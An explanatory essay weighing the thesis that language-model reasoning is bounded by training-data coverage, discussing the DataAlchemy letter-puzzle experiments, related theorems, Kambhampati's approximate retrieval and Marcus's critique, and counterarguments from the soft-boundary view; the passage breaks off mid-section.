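# Is language-model reasoning bounded by the training distribution? The case and the strongest counterarguments

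## What it means for a model to be bounded by its training data

A language model learns from examples to produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Since 2024, developers have released reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer and do much better than their predecessors on mathematics and programming. Researchers disagree about how well this reasoning works on problems unlike the training examples. According to the coverage thesis, a model can reason successfully only within the range of its training data. According to the soft-boundary view, performance weakens gradually as problems become less familiar, and models can solve problems beyond this limit or developers can extend it.

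### How a model learns to write out its reasoning

Training begins with a very large body of text, which software splits into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token that might follow. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, to make the token that does follow a little more probable. The result is the base model. Many developers then add a stage called mid-training, which continues in much the same way on a narrower, higher-quality selection of text.

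Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts. The variety that matters most for reasoning is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model writes several answers to the same question and a checker marks each one right or wrong. Training then adjusts the weights to make the successful attempts more likely. The checker may only compare a number with the known answer, or it may run code against tests. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on an early model of this kind, credits hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computing power more than large-scale human annotation. Much of the text that shapes a reasoning model at this stage is therefore written by the model rather than by people.

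A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text a model writes before its answer. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, the practice began in 2022, when users found that models did better on simple logic and mathematics if they were given some worked solutions or just asked to think step by step. In 2024, OpenAI's o1 became the first model that developers trained to reason step by step unprompted.

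A reasoning trace can help because each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought*, illustrate this with the product 7 × 26. Their imagined model has trained only on products of single digits, multiplications by ten, and additions, so it has seen no example of answering such a problem directly. With a trace, it can write 7 × 2 = 14, then 10 × 14 = 140, then 7 × 6 = 42, then 140 + 42 = 182, and each step is of a kind it saw in training. The example is theoretical, and it assumes the model already has the method of splitting 26 into 20 and 6, though a sceptic would ask how the model acquired it. Traces can also hurt accuracy, because a mistake in an early line can carry through to the answer.

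### Training distribution, coverage and "out of distribution"

The training distribution is the range of examples a model learned from, together with their relative frequencies. Frequency matters because a type of problem that appears twice in a trillion words is in the data but gives the model very little to learn from.

Each stage of training has its own distribution, so a claim about "the training distribution" is incomplete until its author says whether it includes reinforcement learning. Including it can make a large difference. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), an open model from NVIDIA, was trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics, code, science, search, office work and software engineering, among other areas, with sixteen attempts per problem. A task missing from the pretraining text may well have appeared during reinforcement learning.

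Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) point out in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* that nobody really knows what internet-scale text collections contain, so nobody can establish which elementary reasoning steps a base model has already absorbed. Like many researchers in this field, they instead train small models from scratch on artificial problems, which lets them control what the training data contains. This makes the experiments less realistic, because their models have 100 million weights, tiny by current standards, and learned only from generated arithmetic stories.

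With that kind of control one can put a number on unfamiliarity. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, who give the coverage thesis one of its most direct statements, use the total variation distance between the training distribution P and the test distribution Q:

TV(P, Q) = sup |P(A) − Q(A)|, taken over all sets of cases A.

This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any set of cases. It ranges from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they have nothing in common. If half the problems in a test belong to a type that training never contained, the distance is at least 0.5. The paper uses the distance to show that expected error on the test is at most the training error, plus a term proportional to the distance, plus an allowance for the finite sample. Because this is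 only an upper bound, a large distance allows for large errors but doesn't imply that they occur. The distance also doesn't distinguish between absent problems that closely resemble the training problems and those that are entirely unlike them.

Coverage is a finer notion that describes how fully the training data contains the problem types, steps and combinations that a test requires. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) defines it exactly. Suppose the hidden rule is to multiply two numbers and subtract a third, and a learner sees only inputs and results. The pairs (7, 26) and (14, 13) both multiply to 182, so they give the same result whenever the third number is the same. After seeing enough of these matches, the learner can treat the pairs as interchangeable and predict an unseen case containing one from a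 seen case containing the other. An input is covered if a chain of such swaps connects it to a training example. A number k sets how many shared contexts must support each swap, so coverage is weaker when the swaps have less support.

Coverage in this sense depends only on the data, not on the model trained on it. Chang and colleagues claim only that it bounds pattern matching, by which they mean generalization through swaps of this sort. They name other mechanisms that might generalize further, and their experiments deliberately exclude regularities such as a × b = b × a. *The Coverage Principle* (2025), a theoretical paper on pre-training, instead uses "coverage" to mean the probability that a pre-trained model gives to good answers, which is closer to pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

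An example is out of distribution when it comes from a different range or mix of examples than the training data, but researchers apply the term differently. Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, describe a model that has learned to translate English into French and French into German, and must now translate English into German. They call this task out of distribution because training never combined the two steps. Chang and colleagues label a test that combines familiar steps in an unseen way "in-distribution". Two papers can therefore report opposite "out of distribution" results without disagreeing about any fact.

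For the largest models, there may be no sharp line between familiar and unfamiliar input. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, treat unfamiliarity as a continuum. To get one clear case of unfamiliar input, they trained a small model on simple machine-written stories without typing errors, so any misspelling was certain to be new to it.

### Four ways a problem can change

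A baker packs 7 boxes with 26 rolls in each. How many rolls is that? Suppose a model's training, including reinforcement learning, contained thousands of word problems like this one. Some required multiplication and others division, but none required both, and none took more than three operations. Variants of the baker's problem can differ from that training data in four ways.

| Change | New problem | Answer | What is unfamiliar |
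|---|---|---|---|
| New numbers | There are 8 boxes with 34 rolls in each. | 272 | Only the figures |
| New combination of known steps | The baker shares the rolls from the 7 boxes equally among 14 shops. How many does each shop get? | 13 | Division following multiplication |
| Greater length | Starting with the 7 boxes, the baker sells 50 rolls and bakes 78 more each day for six days. How many are left? | 350 | Thirteen operations, if one works day by day |
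| Wholly new operation | In how many different orders can a driver load the 7 boxes? | 5,040 | Counting arrangements |

Changing only the numbers in a problem should not cause a model to fail, since the method of solution stays the same. *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a test of mathematical generalization, excludes such changes for this reason and focuses on variations that alter the path to the solution. Failure when only the numbers change is therefore fairly direct evidence that the model had not learned the method or could not apply it reliably.

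The numbers, names and sizes that can vary in this way are the problem parameters. "Parameter" has other meanings in the same literature, and the experiments of Zhao and colleagues involve all of them. One of their tasks moves each letter of a word n places along the alphabet, so that n = 13 turns APPLE into NCCYR; here n is a problem parameter. They also vary the temperature, a sampling setting that the user picks when running the model and that controls how much chance enters into the choice of each token. Their models have between 62,000 and 14 billion weights, which are also called parameters. When critics complain that answers change with the parameters, they mean problem parameters. Sampling settings make this complaint harder to test, because a model run with some randomness may answer the same question differently on two occasions, and a fair test has to separate that variation from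 the effect of new numbers.

Test problems can be slightly or much longer than those in training. Zhang, Neubig and Yue measure length by counting arithmetic operations, and they train their base models on problems with two to ten. They call eleven to fourteen operations the "edge" range, where the base model still succeeds occasionally, and fifteen to twenty the "hard" range, where it almost never does. They separately test the same calculation in a new setting, a school instead of a zoo, which is a change of problem parameters in the broad sense.

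The driver's question is hard to classify. Its answer is 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and every multiplication in it is familiar, but training lacked the idea of counting the choices for each place in turn. Whether the problem needs a new operation or only a new combination of old ones depends on how finely one divides the work into steps, and a definition of coverage alone doesn't settle that. The same difficulty arises with what Sun and colleagues call transformative problems, where the familiar method becomes unwieldy and a different idea, such as counting too much and then subtracting the excess, gives a short solution.

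### Three claims behind the word "bounded"

The statement that training data bounds reasoning may mean any of three things. The decline claim is that accuracy falls as problems grow less familiar. The recombination claim is that a model can only recombine what its training covered. The absolute claim is that no model will ever solve anything outside its training coverage. A single paper can move from one claim to another. Zhao and colleagues write that reasoning becomes fragile under moderate shifts, which is the decline claim, but they also write that it may come from "memorized or interpolated patterns" rather than logical inference, which is much closer to the recombination claim.

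The claim that performance declines outside the training distribution is widely accepted. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, reports a notable drop even for large pre-trained models, although its main example concerns models trained on one domain and tested on another. Suresh and colleagues misspelled 5% of the words in the questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects. The accuracy of GPT-5-thinking-nano, a small reasoning model, fell from 91.26% to 86.45%, even though in most of its traces it appeared to have detected the errors. The exam tests recall more than long reasoning, and the web contains misspellings, so the result shows that the model is sensitive to a mild disturbance but gives little evidence about how it handles new kinds of problem. Even Goedecke, in *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, a scathing response to Zhao and colleagues,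 grants that reasoning models struggle outside their domain, and adds that the best human reasoners do too.

Researchers disagree about recombination and the absolute limit. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told Quanta Magazine that reasoning models probably perform "approximate retrieval" over their training data, which falls between pattern matching and reasoning but is closer to pattern matching. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said in the same article that the company's model reasons as a human would. Both accept that the models produce real results, including the solution of a famous open mathematical problem in May 2026, so an impressive answer does not settle their disagreement.

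How much the recombination claim limits a model depends on how freely the model can recombine what it learned. If it can only produce near copies of the chains it trained on, it can't handle even the baker's fourteen shops. If it can join any learned steps in any order and to any length, the limit is slight, because even an original formal proof in mathematics is a long arrangement of a few elementary rules. Liang and colleagues give some support to the second possibility by proving that the error on an unseen chain is at most a fixed multiple of the summed errors of its steps, with the same multiple for chains of any length. That sum can still grow as steps are added, and the proof assumes training data for every kind of step the chain needs.

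The absolute claim is the hardest to test. A single success on a problem outside the model's coverage would refute it, but researchers can rarely show that a problem is outside that coverage when the training text is undisclosed. Failures cannot establish the claim, because a later model may succeed. If that model succeeds because its developers added similar problems to its reinforcement learning, both sides can claim the result as support. Proponents of the soft-boundary view can say that the developers moved the limit, and proponents of the coverage thesis can say that the model's abilities still extend exactly as far as its data.

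## The case that training coverage limits reasoning

The argument for the coverage thesis is an inference to the best explanation. Its holders collect several observations about language models, argue that a general method of reasoning would not produce them, and conclude that the models reproduce and blend patterns from their training data. They have not set the argument out in one place, but their versions fit together like this:

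1. Accuracy falls steeply when problems depart from the training distribution, even when a problem only rearranges familiar steps.
2. Accuracy also falls when only the problem parameters change and the problem becomes no harder.
3. The reasoning trace often does not reflect what produced the answer.
4. A model that had learned a general procedure, and used it, would apply it to new parameters and to new arrangements of the same steps.
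5. Patterns from the training data are therefore the best explanation of the model's successes, which will reach only as far as those patterns do.

A model's failure on unfamiliar problems doesn't by itself show that training coverage limits its reasoning, because unfamiliar problems are often harder. A student who knows long division makes more mistakes with nine digits than with three, but that doesn't mean the student memorized the easy cases. Changing only the numbers in a problem can rule out this explanation, since counting a baker's rolls is no harder with 8 boxes of 34 than with 7 boxes of 26. Researchers at Apple have reported that accuracy falls both when puzzles grow longer and when the numbers in school arithmetic problems are changed.

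A reasoning trace that did not produce the model's answer is no evidence of how the model reached it. Someone defending the model therefore cannot cite a multiplication written out line by line in such a trace to show that the model has the procedure and merely slipped. The trace doesn't show that the model lacks a procedure either, because a model might compute an answer soundly in its weights and write something unrelated.

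The argument therefore depends mostly on the assumption that a general procedure would carry over to new cases. This is clearly true of a computer program, but a person or model that occasionally slips while following a procedure would do worse on long problems, and its accuracy would vary a little from one set of numbers to another. Small drops in accuracy are thus weak evidence for the coverage thesis. Supporting the thesis requires cases where accuracy collapses even though the problem has not become longer or harder.

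### DataAlchemy

Zhao and colleagues report such a collapse in a paper released as a preprint in August 2025 and published in the *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics* in July 2026. They built an artificial world, DataAlchemy, in which every problem consists of a string of letters and operations to perform on it. The main experiments use two operations. Rotation is the 13-place move along the alphabet that turned APPLE into NCCYR in the earlier example. Shifting moves every letter one place along the string, and the letter that drops off one end moves to the other. The model must write the string after each operation, so the intermediate string serves as its reasoning trace.

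Take the word PLAN, with the instruction to rotate and then shift. Rotation turns P into C, L into Y, A into N and N into A, which gives CYNA. Shifting this one place to the right brings the final A to the front, and the answer is ACYN. (Some examples in the paper, and the definition in its later version, shift to the left instead, which would give YNAC. The direction makes no difference to the results.)

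The basic model has the same general design as GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, but only four layers and about 68,000 weights. The researchers trained it from scratch on only these puzzles, without reinforcement learning. It got every problem right on familiar chains of operations, but only 0.01% right on an unseen combination of the two familiar operations. It got none right when the test included an operation that was not in the training data.

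| Chains in training | Chain in the test | Correct steps | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| rotate–shift, shift–rotate, shift–shift | rotate–rotate | 100% | 0.01% |
| rotate–rotate, rotate–shift, shift–rotate | shift–shift | 100% | 0.01% |
| rotate–shift | shift–rotate | 0% | 100% |
| shift–rotate | rotate–shift | 0% | 100% |

When the test chain repeated a single operation, the model got the intermediate step right but the final answer wrong. Asked to rotate AAAD twice, moving each letter 13 places through the alphabet each time, it correctly wrote NNNQ but then wrote NNQN instead of AAAD. In the second step, it had shifted the letters' positions instead of rotating them again. In its training data, every opening rotation was followed by a shift, so the rule "after an opening rotation, shift" fitted every example it had seen.

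Even the 0.01% is accidental, because rotating and shifting have the same effect on some strings, such as ANAN, so the wrong operation gives the right answer. This is true of 26 of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings, or 0.006%, which rounds to the figure in the table.

Models reached right answers through wrong steps when they had trained on one order of the two operations and had to use the other. Given PLAN and asked to rotate first, a model that has only shifted first will write NPLA, rotate that, and arrive at ACYN. This answer is correct because the two operations commute, meaning that their order does not affect the result. Rotation changes letters regardless of their positions, and shifting changes positions regardless of the letters. To check this explanation, Zhao and colleagues added a third operation that does not commute with shifting. Models trained on one order of shifting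 and the third operation got 0% of steps and 0% of answers right when tested on the reverse order.

The researchers treat these mismatches as signs of unfaithful traces. That reading is doubtful in the commuting case, because ACYN does follow from NPLA and the trace may well describe what the model did. The model's error was ignoring the order in the instruction. DataAlchemy therefore supports the claim about unfamiliar problems much better than the claim about traces.

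Other tests changed the strings but kept the operations the same. A model trained only on four-letter strings got 0% on strings one or two letters longer or shorter. Asked to rotate and shift IGLLQ, it answered TYYV, when the right answer was TYYDV. Exact-match scoring gives no credit for such a near miss. By edit distance, roughly the share of characters that would have to change, the full output was off by 18% for five-letter strings and 33% for six-letter strings. Performance improved when the researchers packed the training strings into blocks so that their lengths varied. They also trained models on only the letters A to M, and these got 0% on strings made of N to Z. More surprisingly, accuracy also fell to 0% on strings that put familiar letters in an unfamiliar order. This test comes close to changing only the task's parameters, and the failure is hard to attribute to difficulty.

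The number of operations mattered just as much. After training on two-step chains, the model failed on one-step and three-step chains. When asked to rotate AABD once, it produced some stray letters and then the right answer, NNOQ, but it rotated again and finished with AABD, the original string. The one-step failure is particularly useful evidence for the coverage thesis because the problem was easier than those in training, so difficulty can't explain the failure.

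The failures do not seem to be due only to the model's small size of 68,000 weights. When Zhao and colleagues repeated the tests with models of up to 3 billion weights trained from scratch, the larger ones learned familiar chains faster but still failed on unfamiliar ones. The researchers also fine-tuned two existing models, continuing their training on examples of the puzzle. On unseen combinations, LLaMA3-8B scored 8.52% and Qwen3-14B-Instruct 0.01%. On chains one step longer or shorter, the only score above zero was 0.26%. However, the fine-tuning used about three million examples of one narrow puzzle, which may itself have made the models rigid. The experiment also did not test how either model would have done if given an explanation of the two operations in English instead.

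When the researchers added the missing chain to the training data, the model learned it quickly, even when it made up only 0.015% of the data. They call such fine-tuning a patch because it slightly widens the range of problems familiar to the model without fixing the underlying weakness. A proponent of the soft-boundary view could reply that a model that needed so few examples must already have had most of what the new chain requires.

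Zhao and colleagues changed their wording between the preprint and the published version. In the preprint's abstract, they wrote that the distance between training data and test questions "bounded" the effectiveness of reasoning traces, but in the published abstract they wrote that it "governed" it. "Governed" implies only that effectiveness declines as the distance grows, while "bounded" suggests a limit. "Bounded" still appears in the discussion at the end of the revised text.

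### The two theorems

Zhao and colleagues also offer mathematics in support of their view. Their Theorem 3.1 is the upper bound on test error described earlier. In full it reads:

R_test ≤ R_train + 2B·Δ + B·√(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

R_test is the expected error on the test, and R_train is the average error on the training examples. B is the largest possible error on a single answer, Δ is the total variation distance between the training and test distributions, n is the number of training examples, and δ is the accepted probability that the inequality fails. If a wrong answer has an error of 1 and a right answer has an error of 0, then B = 1. With 450,000 training examples and δ = 0.05, the last term is about 0.002. If the model makes no errors in training and the test comes from the same distribution, the bound implies that its expected test error is below 0.2%.

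Once the distance reaches 0.5, the middle term alone equals 1, and the theorem only limits the error rate to 100%. In the test with unseen combinations, none of the test problems' chains occurred in training, so the distance is 1, the maximum. The theorem is therefore compatible with both the total failure that the researchers observed and perfect success. The preprint had a different middle term, based on a family of distances that includes the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move the examples of one distribution to turn it into the other. That term could in principle distinguish problems similar to the training problems from very different ones, but using it requires first defining how far apart two reasoning problems are.

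Theorem 5.1, in the preprint, is meant to establish a point beyond which reasoning breaks down. It begins with a score for the novelty of a problem C:

TGC(C) = α·(number of unseen letters) + β·(number of unseen operations) + γ·(1 if the sequence of operations is unseen, otherwise 0) + C_T

Here α, β and γ are weights for the kinds of novelty, and C_T is a constant for the task. The theorem then states that above a threshold τ the chance of a correct answer falls at least exponentially:

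P(correct | C) ≤ e^(−δ·(TGC(C) − τ))

The proof assumes that every novel element multiplies the chance of success by a fixed fraction below one, independently of the others. If one unseen letter halves the chance, two reduce it to a quarter and three to an eighth. This assumption is already exponential decline, so the theorem only restates it. A proponent of the soft-boundary view would question that very assumption.

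The proof's definition of the threshold τ also leaves no safe zone before the decline begins. It sets τ = ln(P₀)/δ, where P₀ is the chance of success on a fully familiar problem. Because P₀ is at most 1, its logarithm is at most zero, and so is τ. The novelty score cannot be negative if the weights and the constant are not negative, so no problem can score below the threshold. The formula therefore cannot describe a critical point like the one in the theorem's name, and the paper's case for the coverage thesis has to rest on its experiments.

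### Approximate retrieval

The experiments with letters show where a small model fails, but not how a large one succeeds. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024) proposes that large models rely on approximate retrieval. A database returns stored records exactly, whereas a language model rebuilds a probable continuation word by word. A model that works this way can't guarantee an exact copy of even a text that appeared many times in its training data. It will also readily mix pieces of several texts into something nobody has written, which would explain both its inventiveness and its fabrications.

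A correct answer doesn't show whether a model reasoned its way there or retrieved the answer. Kambhampati illustrates this with an old interview question, "Why are manhole covers round?" The first candidate to hear it had to think. Today a good answer mostly shows that the candidate has practised on collections of interview questions, and a language model has been trained on far more of them than any person could study.

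Kambhampati's group tried to separate the two explanations using Blocks World, a standard test for planning programs in which stacks of blocks must be rearranged through a sequence of permitted moves. GPT-4 produced correct plans for about 30% of the problems, more than its predecessors. The researchers then replaced the names of the actions and objects with names that gave no hint of their meaning. The logic of the problems stayed the same, and ordinary planning programs have no trouble with such changes, but GPT-4's performance fell sharply. Only the parameters had changed, so the result fits the second statement of the argument closely. It is limited as evidence about current systems, because GPT-4 dates from 2023 and was not a reasoning model. People would also find a puzzle harder without its familiar words.

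Kambhampati divides planning into two parts: knowing the available actions and the usual recipes, and assembling that knowledge into a plan whose steps don't interfere with each other. Language models are good at the first part, but someone who asks for a wedding plan and never carries it out may not notice that the second is missing.

Kambhampati counts a good guess as reasoning only if the guesser can also establish from first principles that it is right. Unlike the coverage thesis, this demand for a guarantee sets no limit on how many new problems approximate retrieval might solve. Kambhampati recommends using models to generate ideas, provided that a separate program or an expert checks their output. The recombination claim follows from this account only if we also assume that retrieval combines known pieces poorly when they interact. The Blocks World results suggest that this is true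 of GPT-4, but the definition of retrieval doesn't imply it.

### The inference horizon

Reasoning models posed a problem for this account, because they did much better on the planning tasks that their predecessors had failed. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, offer an explanation that still relies on retrieval. In their account, the base model can already generate plausible solutions, some of them correct. A checker judges these solutions, and reinforcement learning builds its verdicts into the model's weights, much as a person who has worked through enough multiplication problems comes to recall the products. Developers can then train further models on the successful solutions and repeat the process with longer problems.

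Each round extends what Kambhampati calls the inference horizon, the length of reasoning over which the model can follow steps reliably. Someone who understands the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs, can apply it to any number of discs, given enough time. A model with an inference horizon has learned what the method's output looks like up to some length, and has little basis for producing further steps beyond that. Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine in 2026 that newer models appear to have extended the horizon, though unevenly, and that they probably still have not learned the underlying algorithms in most cases.

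The reasoning trace has a humbler function on this view. If T is the task and PA some additional text, which the researchers call a prompt augmentation, then for many tasks there is a PA such that

P(the model solves T, given T + PA) > P(the model solves T, given T alone)

Kambhampati and colleagues offer prompt augmentation as a speculation worth investigating: training finds additional text that raises the chance of success, and nothing in the reward requires that text to be a valid argument. In Quanta Magazine, Kambhampati compared producing this text to mumbling words to oneself to jog the memory. He and his colleagues cite experiments in which models reached right answers through invalid traces, and they regard the "aha" in some traces as an imitation of human writing. They accept that some traces will make sense to a reader, and object only to relying on traces to do so.

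The idea of a horizon explains why progress has been fastest in mathematics and programming, where a checker can mark millions of attempts. It also fits the results of *R-Horizon*, a test presented in 2026 that links several problems so that each depends on earlier ones. Even the most advanced models in that study did markedly worse on the linked problems, and reinforcement learning on such chains improved performance. But the soft-boundary view also predicts all of this. The two accounts differ on what happens just beyond the practised length. A model that had learned the method would get worse only as fast as its small errors add up, while a model that had learned what the method's output looks like would fail much more abruptly.

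### Marcus and the training space

The idea that neural networks fail beyond their training examples is much older than language models. The scientist and author Gary Marcus has defended it since 1998 and set out the theory behind it in *The Algebraic Mind* (2001). An English speaker who can form "walking" from "walk" can do the same with a verb heard for the first time, because the rule, stem plus "-ing", applies to any stem. Marcus calls such rules relations between variables, or algebraic rules. A variable is a placeholder that can be filled by anything of the right kind, even something never encountered before. Marcus argues in the book that the ordinary neural networks of the time had no such placeholders and so could not truly learn these rules.

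Marcus's best-known demonstration tests whether networks can learn a very simple rule, which is to output whatever they are given. The networks were trained to copy binary numbers, but every training example was even and so ended in 0. They learned to copy even numbers, including ones they had not seen, but failed on odd numbers. A person shown that 00100 yields 00100 and 00110 yields 00110 would expect 00111 to yield 00111, but a network of this kind tends to answer 00110.

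This happens because training changes each connection's weight in proportion to the signal that passes through it. The last digit was always 0 in training, so the connections from it carried no signal and their weights never changed. Meanwhile, the network learned to output 0 for that digit. Nothing it learned about copying the other four digits could transfer to the last one.

In a 1999 experiment in *Science*, Marcus and colleagues found that seven-month-old infants who had listened for a few minutes to sequences with a pattern of repetition could recognize that pattern in new material, while a standard network could not. In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), Marcus describes the training examples as a cloud of points, the training space. He argues that a network can interpolate, or fill in cases within the cloud, but cannot extrapolate to cases outside it.

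Later researchers proved part of this. *Generalizing Outside the Training Set* and a longer paper by the same group, *Invariance, encodings, and generalization* (2021), consider a learner that must judge whether two parts of a word are identical. If the training words contain neither Y nor Z, a person who has learned the rule will still accept YY and reject YZ. Many learning algorithms will give YY and YZ the same verdict, because nothing in the training data distinguishes Y from Z in the second position. The proof covers standard deep networks trained in the usual way, but only for certain ways of encoding the letters. If the encoding gives letters shared features, what the network learns about one letter can carry over to another.

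Marcus's original result applies most directly to inputs with wholly new features. DataAlchemy's test with the letters N to Z is close to Marcus's test with odd numbers, because the model had never trained on problems containing those letters. In a large language model, almost every token has appeared in many contexts, and the model has learned an encoding for it that reflects its similarities to other tokens. The numbers 8 and 34 in a problem about rolls are therefore very different from a digit that was always 0 in training. Marcus's result gives less reason to expect failure on new arrangements of familiar features, which is what most reasoning problems involve.

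The term "interpolation" is also ambiguous. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) count a new case as an interpolation only if it lies within the smallest convex region that contains all the training points. They show that this almost never happens when the data have more than a hundred dimensions. By that definition, even a network's routine successes are extrapolations. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes a way to keep the older intuition that networks interpolate. A network may learn to unfold the complicated surface on which its data lie, and then interpolate in the simpler space that results. In that case, the training data alone are not enough to determine which problems are within range, because the answer also depends on the representation the network has learned.

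In 2018, Marcus mentioned another possible solution, widening the training space by adding more varied examples, but he judged it more useful for images than for language. Developers of reasoning models have since done this for language on a very large scale, by generating problems and training on the answers that pass a check, and their models have improved greatly. This counts against Marcus's estimate of the method, but it is consistent with the principle that networks generalize within their training range if that range has grown.

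In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* (2025), Marcus takes Apple's results on puzzles as confirmation of both the argument from training distributions and Kambhampati's criticism of reasoning traces. Marcus writes that generalizations "tend to break down" outside the training distribution, which is a weaker claim than saying they always do. Marcus also concedes that many people would fail the Tower of Hanoi with eight discs, but replies that we build machines to do better than people at such tasks.

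Marcus notes in that essay that programs for solving the Tower of Hanoi are freely available on the web, and he quotes one of the Apple researchers as saying that giving the models the algorithm did not help. The method was therefore almost certainly in the training data, and in some trials it was also in the prompt. If coverage means access to the method, lack of coverage can't explain these failures. It can explain them only if coverage means practice with worked sequences of about the required length. Kambhampati suggests this in a message that Marcus quotes, which describes reasoning models as "learning to approximate the unfolding of an algorithm over increasing inference lengths". On that reading, the coverage thesis predicts that accuracy should collapse soon after problems exceed the longest sequences the model has practised, even when the prompt includes the full method.

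## The case that the limit is soft

Proponents of the soft-boundary view accept that models do worse on unfamiliar problems, sometimes much worse, but deny that these failures reveal a limit set by the training data. Some of their objections are to the theorems and letter puzzles of Zhao and colleagues. Others are to the notions of reasoning and coverage that every version of the argument depends on.

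### What an upper bound leaves open

The main theorem of Zhao and colleagues only caps a model's error, so it allows both perfect success and total failure on unfamiliar problems. When errors lie between 0 and B, replacing the middle term 2B·Δ with B·Δ gives a tighter cap. If a model makes no mistakes on familiar problems and half of a test is unfamiliar, the tighter cap is 50%, which still allows the model to fail every unfamiliar problem.

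To support the coverage thesis, a theorem would have to show that the minimum possible error rises with distance from the training examples. Distance alone doesn't imply this, because a short computer program that rotates and shifts letters makes no mistakes on any string, however far the string is from the examples. The proof would therefore need an assumption that rules out models that work like this program, but the dispute is about whether models can work that way.

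The failure-threshold theorem assumes that novel elements reduce the chance of success independently of each other. In the revised paper, Zhao and colleagues moved the theorem to an appendix and named this assumption in the theorem's statement as a "multiplicative failure model". They still describe the threshold as positive, which their formula doesn't allow. Independence is a better assumption for random errors than for missing knowledge. A model that has learned to shift any letter should find the tenth unseen letter no harder than the first, and a model that hasn't learned this will probably fail at the first. Their results also suggest that their novelty score leaves something out. After the same kind of fine-tuning, LLaMA3-8B did better than the larger Qwen3-14B-Instruct on the same unseen combination, so size alone doesn't explain the difference.

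For problems of unfamiliar length, the revised paper offers a formula instead of a theorem:

ε(L) = ε₀ + (1 − ε₀)·(1 − exp(−(L − L_train)² / 2σ²))

Here ε(L) is the error at length L, L_train is the training length, ε₀ is the error at that length, and σ is a width that researchers must fit to the data. Zhao and colleagues call the formula an ansatz, meaning an assumed form, and support it with a heuristic argument. The curve has no sharp cutoff, so the limit is soft, but the theory doesn't determine how soft. If ε₀ is zero and σ is 1, the predicted error is 39% at one unit beyond the training length and 86% at two. If σ is 10, the figures are 0.5% and 2%. In the experiments, a model trained on four-letter strings got every five-letter string wrong, a steeper rise in error than in either example. To fit that result, σ would have to be about a third of a letter or less.

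The critics' best answer is that their argument rests on the experiments and the mathematics only frames the question. They can add, more generally, that where the training data contain no examples of a given kind, nothing in the data favours the right continuation over a wrong one, so success depends on which of the rules that fit the data a model tends to learn. This fits the DataAlchemy results, where the models tended to learn wrong rules. But that tendency depends on training, and it may differ between a small model trained on letter puzzles and a large one trained on much of the web.

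### Size and variety

Goedecke objects that the letter puzzles test computation rather than reasoning. He takes reasoning to mean choosing between approaches and abandoning one that isn't working, which is why the traces of reasoning models contain so many phrases like "wait" and "what if we tried". A chain of rotations and shifts has only one route to the answer, and the format doesn't let the model backtrack. He adds that the model was far too small, and doubts that anyone could have built a reasoning model even on GPT-3.5, the much larger system behind the first version of ChatGPT.

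Zhao and colleagues have a good answer on size. They trained models of two designs from scratch, with these numbers of weights:

| Design | Sizes |
|---|---|
| GPT | 68,000; 589,000; 4.8 million; 35 million; 540 million; 3 billion |
| LLaMA | 62,000; 631,000; 6 million; 60 million; 623 million; 3 billion |

The failures were much the same at every model size, and changing the temperature from almost zero to 1 made little difference. Goedecke doubted that the results would carry over even to a model with a billion weights, but for these puzzles they do.

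The training data had little variety, with only two or three operations for models of every size. Two operations allow four two-step chains, so a model trained on three of them can be tested on only one new chain. If a rotation at the start is always followed by a shift, the data contain no evidence that the model needs to read the second instruction. A bigger model fits the data more quickly but doesn't make them less ambiguous. Fifty operations would allow 2,500 two-step chains, and reading each instruction would be a far simpler rule than memorizing which operation usually follows which. Scaling up only the model therefore can't show the effect of scaling up both model and variety, as developers of large models have done.

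A critic can answer the charge that this is mere computation by arguing that reasoning includes computation. Someone who considers three approaches to a problem still has to carry each one out, and a model that can't apply a known operation twice in a row won't get far with any of them. This seems right as far as it goes, and it means DataAlchemy tests a skill that reasoning needs, though under conditions that made the skill unusually hard to learn.

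### The cost of repair

Zhao and colleagues fixed a model's failure on a chain of operations missing from its training data by adding new data, a share of about 0.015%. If that share refers to one full set of four-letter strings, the fix took about 69 examples. The model could then apply the new chain to strings in general. So few examples can't have taught it two operations on hundreds of thousands of strings. The model had lacked evidence that the steps could occur in that arrangement.

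The researchers call this a patch and reply that fixing each failure after it appears is unsustainable. Their objection matters in practice because users will keep bringing problems that nobody anticipated. It is also better supported by their experiments with unfamiliar strings than by those with unfamiliar chains, where the limit moved easily. With unfamiliar strings, the model recovered quickly only if the added strings closely resembled the test strings. When the two differed by three edits, accuracy stayed near its lowest level.

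How sharp the limit looks depends partly on the scoring. By exact match, accuracy collapses at the first unfamiliar combination. The edit distance instead forms a slope, from 0 on familiar chains to 0.13 on unseen combinations, 0.17 on chains with one new operation and 0.30 on chains made only of new ones. Disturbing the wording of the questions produced a slope even under exact matching. The researchers inserted, deleted or replaced tokens at random and tested the two fine-tuned models:

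| Noise level | LLaMA3-8B | Qwen3-14B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 32.30% | 9.96% |
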